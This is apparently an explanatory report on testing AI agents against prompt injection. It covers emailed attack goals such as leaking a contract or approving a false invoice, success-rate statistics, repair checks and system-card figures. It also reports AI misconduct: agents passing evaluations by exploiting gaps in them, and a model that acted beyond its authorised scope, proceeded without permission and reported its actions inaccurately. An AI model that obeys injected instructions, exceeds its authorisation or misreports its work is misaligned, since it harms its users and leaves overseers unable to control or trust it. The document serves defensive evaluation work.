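The tester starts with the threat model. The attacker is an outsider who wants the agent to do something harmful, such as forward a confidential contract or approve a false invoice. The attacker knows which agent the company uses, but not its system prompt. The company expects its mail filter to block a sender after about ten suspicious messages, so the tester sets the attempt budget at ten per goal.

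The tester then writes 200 attack goals, words each one in five ways and runs each version ten times, for 10,000 runs in total. Every run starts from an identical copy of a mailbox with invented staff and documents. A program checks whether the agent sent the contract or approved the invoice, which leaves less room for judge error than judging a piece of text would.

The ten runs of each version measure consistency, and the five wordings measure stability. If the tester only wanted an average failure rate, 10,000 goals run once each would give a more precise figure. But good goals take time to write, and with single runs the tester couldn't tell an effective wording from a lucky attempt.

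To measure predictability, the tester builds a forecaster, a program that reads an email and predicts whether the agent will obey it. The tester trains the forecaster on the results from 100 goals and scores it on the other 100. The test also needs harmless emails, because an agent that ignored every message would resist every attack.

### Which figures to report

Suppose the test produces these results:

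| Number of goals | Result of the 50 runs for each goal | Successful attacks in total |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | No attack succeeded | 0 |
| 20 | One attack succeeded | 20 |
| 6 | One wording succeeded all ten times, the other four never | 60 |
| 4 | Every wording succeeded five times in ten | 100 |

Suppose also that 15 of the forecaster's 100 unseen goals had at least one successful attack, and that it flagged 12 of them. The company can use each figure for a different decision:

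| Figure | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs in which the attack succeeded | 1.8% | How many incidents to plan for if many attackers try once each |
| ASR at 10 attempts | 6.8% | Whether to release the agent |
| Versions with different results across ten runs | 4% | Whether to limit repeated emails |
| Goals on which one wording always worked and the others never did | 6 of 200 | Whether a repair must cover more than the wording tested |
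| Vulnerable goals that the forecaster flagged | 12 of 15 | Whether to hold suspicious emails for a person to check |

The ASR is calculated as if the attacker's ten attempts were a random selection from the 50 runs for each goal. If every goal had the same 1.8% chance of success per attempt, the ASR would be 17% instead of 6.8%.

Limiting repeated emails would help with the 24 goals for which the same wording works only some of the time. It would do much less for the six goals for which one wording always works, because an attacker who knows that wording can succeed with a single email.

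The tester should calculate margins of error by goal, because the 50 runs for each goal form a cluster. The 95% interval around the 1.8% is then roughly 0.7% to 2.9%. Treating all 10,000 runs as independent would give 1.5% to 2.1%, which is far too narrow. The report should also list severe outcomes separately, so that a leaked payroll file isn't averaged together with misfiled messages.

### A failure that appears once in 50 runs

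Twenty goals in the example had a single success in 50 runs. The tester should read the logs of those runs first, because the checking program or the simulated mailbox may be at fault. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's logs for agents that had passed a test by exploiting a gap in it. They found such successes in at least 4.8% of the logs on an internal benchmark of software vulnerabilities and at least 0.3% on another benchmark. A false success rate of 0.3% would produce 30 false successes in 10,000 runs, more than the 20 single successes in the example.

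Even if the finding is real, its rate is very uncertain. One success in 50 runs has a 95% interval from 0.05% to 10.6%. One success also doesn't show that this goal is weaker than the others, because if all 200 goals had a failure probability of 0.1% per run, about ten of them would have at least one success in 50 runs. The tester should therefore run the successful version another few hundred times and leave the original success out of the new estimate.

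Saved runs can also show where the agent goes wrong. Suppose the agent reads the email, opens the contract and then sends it. The tester can restart the run many times from each of these steps. If the attack succeeds in 2% of runs restarted after the agent reads the email, but 90% of those restarted after it opens the contract, the company knows it needs a check before the agent opens confidential files.

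A repair is more urgent when the attack does more harm or has more opportunities to work. If an attack works once in 200 attempts and puts a message in the wrong folder, the repair can wait. If an attack with the same success rate forwards payroll data, and someone sends it to 1,000 employees who each use their own agent, the company can expect about five leaks.

### Checking a repair

Suppose an attack succeeded in 10% of runs and the company has changed the agent to stop it. If the change did nothing, the chance of 29 clean runs in a row would be 0.9^29, or 4.7%. That is the smallest number of runs that brings the chance below 5%. Rarer failures need many more:

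| Failure rate before the repair | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Twenty-nine clean runs are evidence that the repair lowered the failure rate, but the flaw may remain. The 95% upper bound on the new rate is still 9.8%, and bringing it below 1% takes about 300 clean runs.

The calculation also treats the old failure rate as known. If the 10% came from five failures in 50 runs, the true rate could have been as low as 3.3%, and 29 clean runs would then occur 38% of the time without any repair. Running the agent more times before repairing it reduces this problem.

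Trying many repairs makes it more likely that an ineffective one will pass by chance. If a team tests 20 changes that do nothing and accepts any that passes 29 runs, it has a 62% chance of accepting at least one. The tester should confirm the chosen repair with a fresh set of runs.

Those runs should include wordings that the people making the repair haven't seen. A filter that blocks one sentence from the attacker's email would pass every rerun of that email but fail once the sentence was paraphrased. The tester should also rerun the harmless emails, in case the repair makes the agent refuse ordinary work.

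### Testing again after an update

Repairs and new model versions both change the system. Pan and colleagues say that a company should document every change to a model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow and retest the affected parts, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid. The affected parts are hard to identify in advance, because retraining a language model can change its responses to requests that the retraining was not meant to affect. After adding a calendar tool, the tester might need to retest only the goals that involve the calendar and a sample of the rest. After a model update, the tester should run all 200 goals again.

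A quick version with two runs per wording takes 2,000 runs instead of 10,000. If the update has created a flaw that makes the model fail 20% of the time on every wording of a goal, the ten runs of that goal will miss it 11% of the time. If the failure rate is 2%, they will miss it 82% of the time. The quick test is therefore suitable for finding large changes between releases, but not for approving a release.

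Where the old version is still available, the tester should run it alongside the new one, because a change in the simulated mailbox could otherwise look like a change in the agent. A fixed set of attacks lets the tester compare versions, but developers may train against it and attackers will change their methods, so each round also needs new attacks.

### Four hundred runs against one target

Companies can also use language models as automated testers that search for security flaws. The tester's own inconsistency then affects the result. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four models attack the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times each. The server ran three weak services, and the instructions stayed the same throughout. The table shows how many runs broke into each number of services:

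| Model | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 0 | 7 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 6 | 2 | 61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 6 | 38 | 56 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B | 21 | 18 | 36 | 25 |

Qwen failed to break in at all in 21 of its 100 runs, although all three flaws were there every time. It found one of the flaws in only 44 runs. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its own server has that flaw, and one run of Qwen doesn't find it. If Qwen never raises false alarms, the chance that the flaw is there falls only to 36%. If the flaw is there, five independent runs would all miss it about 5.5% of the time.

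Testing a real server would probably take more runs than this, because Erdem chose simple, well-known flaws and used a controlling program that prompted the models to move on when they got stuck. The models are also old or small, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how the best automated testers perform now. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. With 30 runs, the margin of error around a 50% success rate is about 18 percentage points, so testers can detect only large differences.

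The sequence of attack stages varied between runs, as did the results. GPT-4o mini followed 98 different sequences in 100 runs, while Gemini followed 48. A tester whose runs vary may find more flaws over many runs, even if any single run is less likely to find them all.

### Records that allow a replay

Claude's results show why testers need detailed logs. Thirty-nine of its runs ended early because Anthropic's servers were overloaded. An early draft of Erdem's paper counted these server errors as refusals and reported that Claude refused 42% of the time. A later check of the logs found no refusals. Claude broke into all three services in each of the other 61 runs, so without the server errors it might have been the most consistent of the four models instead of the second most consistent.

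Erdem also discovered that the controlling program had not set a temperature for Claude, which nobody could have found from the success rates alone. Claude ran at the default of 1.0 while the other models ran at 0.3, so comparisons of how much their routes varied are unreliable.

For each run, a tester should save the exact model version, system prompt, sampling settings and seed, along with the attacker's email and the starting state of the mailbox. The log should also contain the agent's permissions, every tool call and result, any server error, and the judge's version and verdict. These records let someone see what happened and restart the run from any point. A hosted model may still produce different output on a rerun because of batching and rounding. To estimate how likely a failure is to recur, the tester needs new runs.

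### Attempt budgets in system cards

Developers publish some of these figures in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 put the chance of a successful prompt injection at 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th when the model operated a computer through its screen.

In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios that attackers broke at least once. These are the results with extended reasoning and without additional safeguards:

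| Type of task | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Operating a computer screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

Attackers succeeded on almost the same share of attempts in programming tasks as in tasks that involved operating a screen. All of the roughly 15 successful attacks on the screen tasks came from one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. The successful attacks on the programming tasks were spread over a third of the scenarios, so the failures there would probably take more work to repair.

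With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browsing scenarios. By the rule of three, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be broken within ten attempts. Anthropic describes its threat model as deliberately permissive, because the attackers could practise on the test scenarios, which real attackers usually cannot do.

The card also compares models at 1, 10 and 15 attempts on a benchmark that Gray Swan developed with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI and several developers. The chance of a successful attack rose from 0.2% at one attempt to 2.0% at 15 for Opus 5, and from 3.1% to 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison doesn't separate the models from their safeguards, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and tested the others through public services that may have had some.

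OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses different measures for different attacks. For jailbreaks over several turns, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of n attempts, so its score is 1 minus the ASR at n attempts. For indirect prompt injection, OpenAI averages over single queries and reports that the model resisted 99.79% of them. That figure is not comparable with Anthropic's result for 15 attempts. A failure rate of 0.21% per query would become 3.1% over 15 attempts if every scenario were equally vulnerable, but less if a few scenarios caused most of the failures.

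Both developers acknowledge uncertainty in only some of their results. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks and warns in its alignment results that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Anthropic attributes the difference between success rates of 0.39% and 0.43% to noise, because it came from one extra success in 2,800 attempts. But Anthropic also highlights the best scores in its tables without accounting for margins of error.

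### Advice and practice at public bodies

CAISI, a public body, tried each attack 25 times in its hijacking tests. Hamin and Edelman discuss whether a result is valid rather than how many runs it needs. They recommend reading the logs for signs of cheating, closing loopholes in the tasks, and standardising what agents may do in each benchmark so that different testers get comparable results. NIST has drafted a general method called TEVV-Athlon. As Pan and colleagues summarise it, testers state their objectives, build evaluations suited to the context, take the measurements and question the evidence.

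Britain's AISI reported its tests of GPT-6 Astra as rates over many simulated runs. The model carried out a simulated attack outside its authorised scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none in a smaller set of runs for GPT-5.5, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The zero is hard to interpret without the number of runs, because a model with Sol's rate would have about a 5% chance of producing no attacks in 46 runs. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the models may have recognised the simulation.

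### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model's reports to users about what it had done were also less accurate than its predecessor's.

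Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model "occasionally" went ahead without asking for permission. A few successful demonstrations could easily miss such an intermittent failure.

The new model was, however, less likely to give up on a difficult task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. A test that measured only completed tasks might therefore have favoured the new model. The decline between versions shows why testers need to repeat scope tests after an update, even if the model has become more capable.

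This was arguably a release decision about reliability, because the problem was how dependably the model followed limits. But the news reports give no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse the model was than its predecessor, or whether OpenAI was more concerned about the number of violations or their severity.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes improvements in professional work and efficiency but gives no figure for how often the new model exceeds its scope, so the release alone is weak evidence that OpenAI has solved the problem.

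### When one success is enough

A security team might object that one successful attack with severe consequences matters more than any success rate. If an email can make the agent send out the payroll, the company should start work on a fix whether the attack worked once in 50 runs or every time.

But the company still has to decide what to release, and a rule against any model that has ever failed would exclude every model in Gray Swan's competition, even the most resistant. The company also needs rates when it has several severe flaws to repair or wants to know whether a repair has worked.

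The objection is strong for the most serious outcomes because no practical number of clean runs can show that they are rare enough. A company that cannot accept even one payroll leak should not give the agent access to the payroll.

### Randomness as a defence

Another objection is that inconsistency can help the defender by making attacks harder to reproduce. Joshi and colleagues similarly argued that determinism makes any successful attack work every time.

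Randomness in an agent limits the damage from an attack that someone has already tested. Suppose an attacker has 100 possible emails. Two of them always work against a deterministic agent and the rest never do, while each of the 100 works 2% of the time against a random agent. The attacker's first attempt has a 2% chance of success in both cases. But once the attacker finds an email that always works, they can send it to 1,000 companies that use the same deterministic agent and succeed at all of them. Any email sent to 1,000 companies that use the random agent would succeed at about 20.

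Randomness also makes repairs harder to confirm, so it is more useful against flaws the company hasn't found than against those it has. On the deterministic agent, the company can block the two emails and confirm the block with one run of each. On the random agent, confirming that a repair has had any effect on a single email takes 149 clean runs.

Randomness also protects better when someone is monitoring for failed attacks. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts increase an attacker's chance of detection. An attacker can practise on another copy of a deterministic agent and then send the target a single email, but practice doesn't help against the random agent, where a successful attack on one particular company takes 50 attempts on average. If nobody notices the failed attempts, the attacker can keep trying.

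SmoothLLM combines randomness with a majority vote, which can lower the probability of failure, whereas unpredictable behavior alone does not change how often an agent fails on average.
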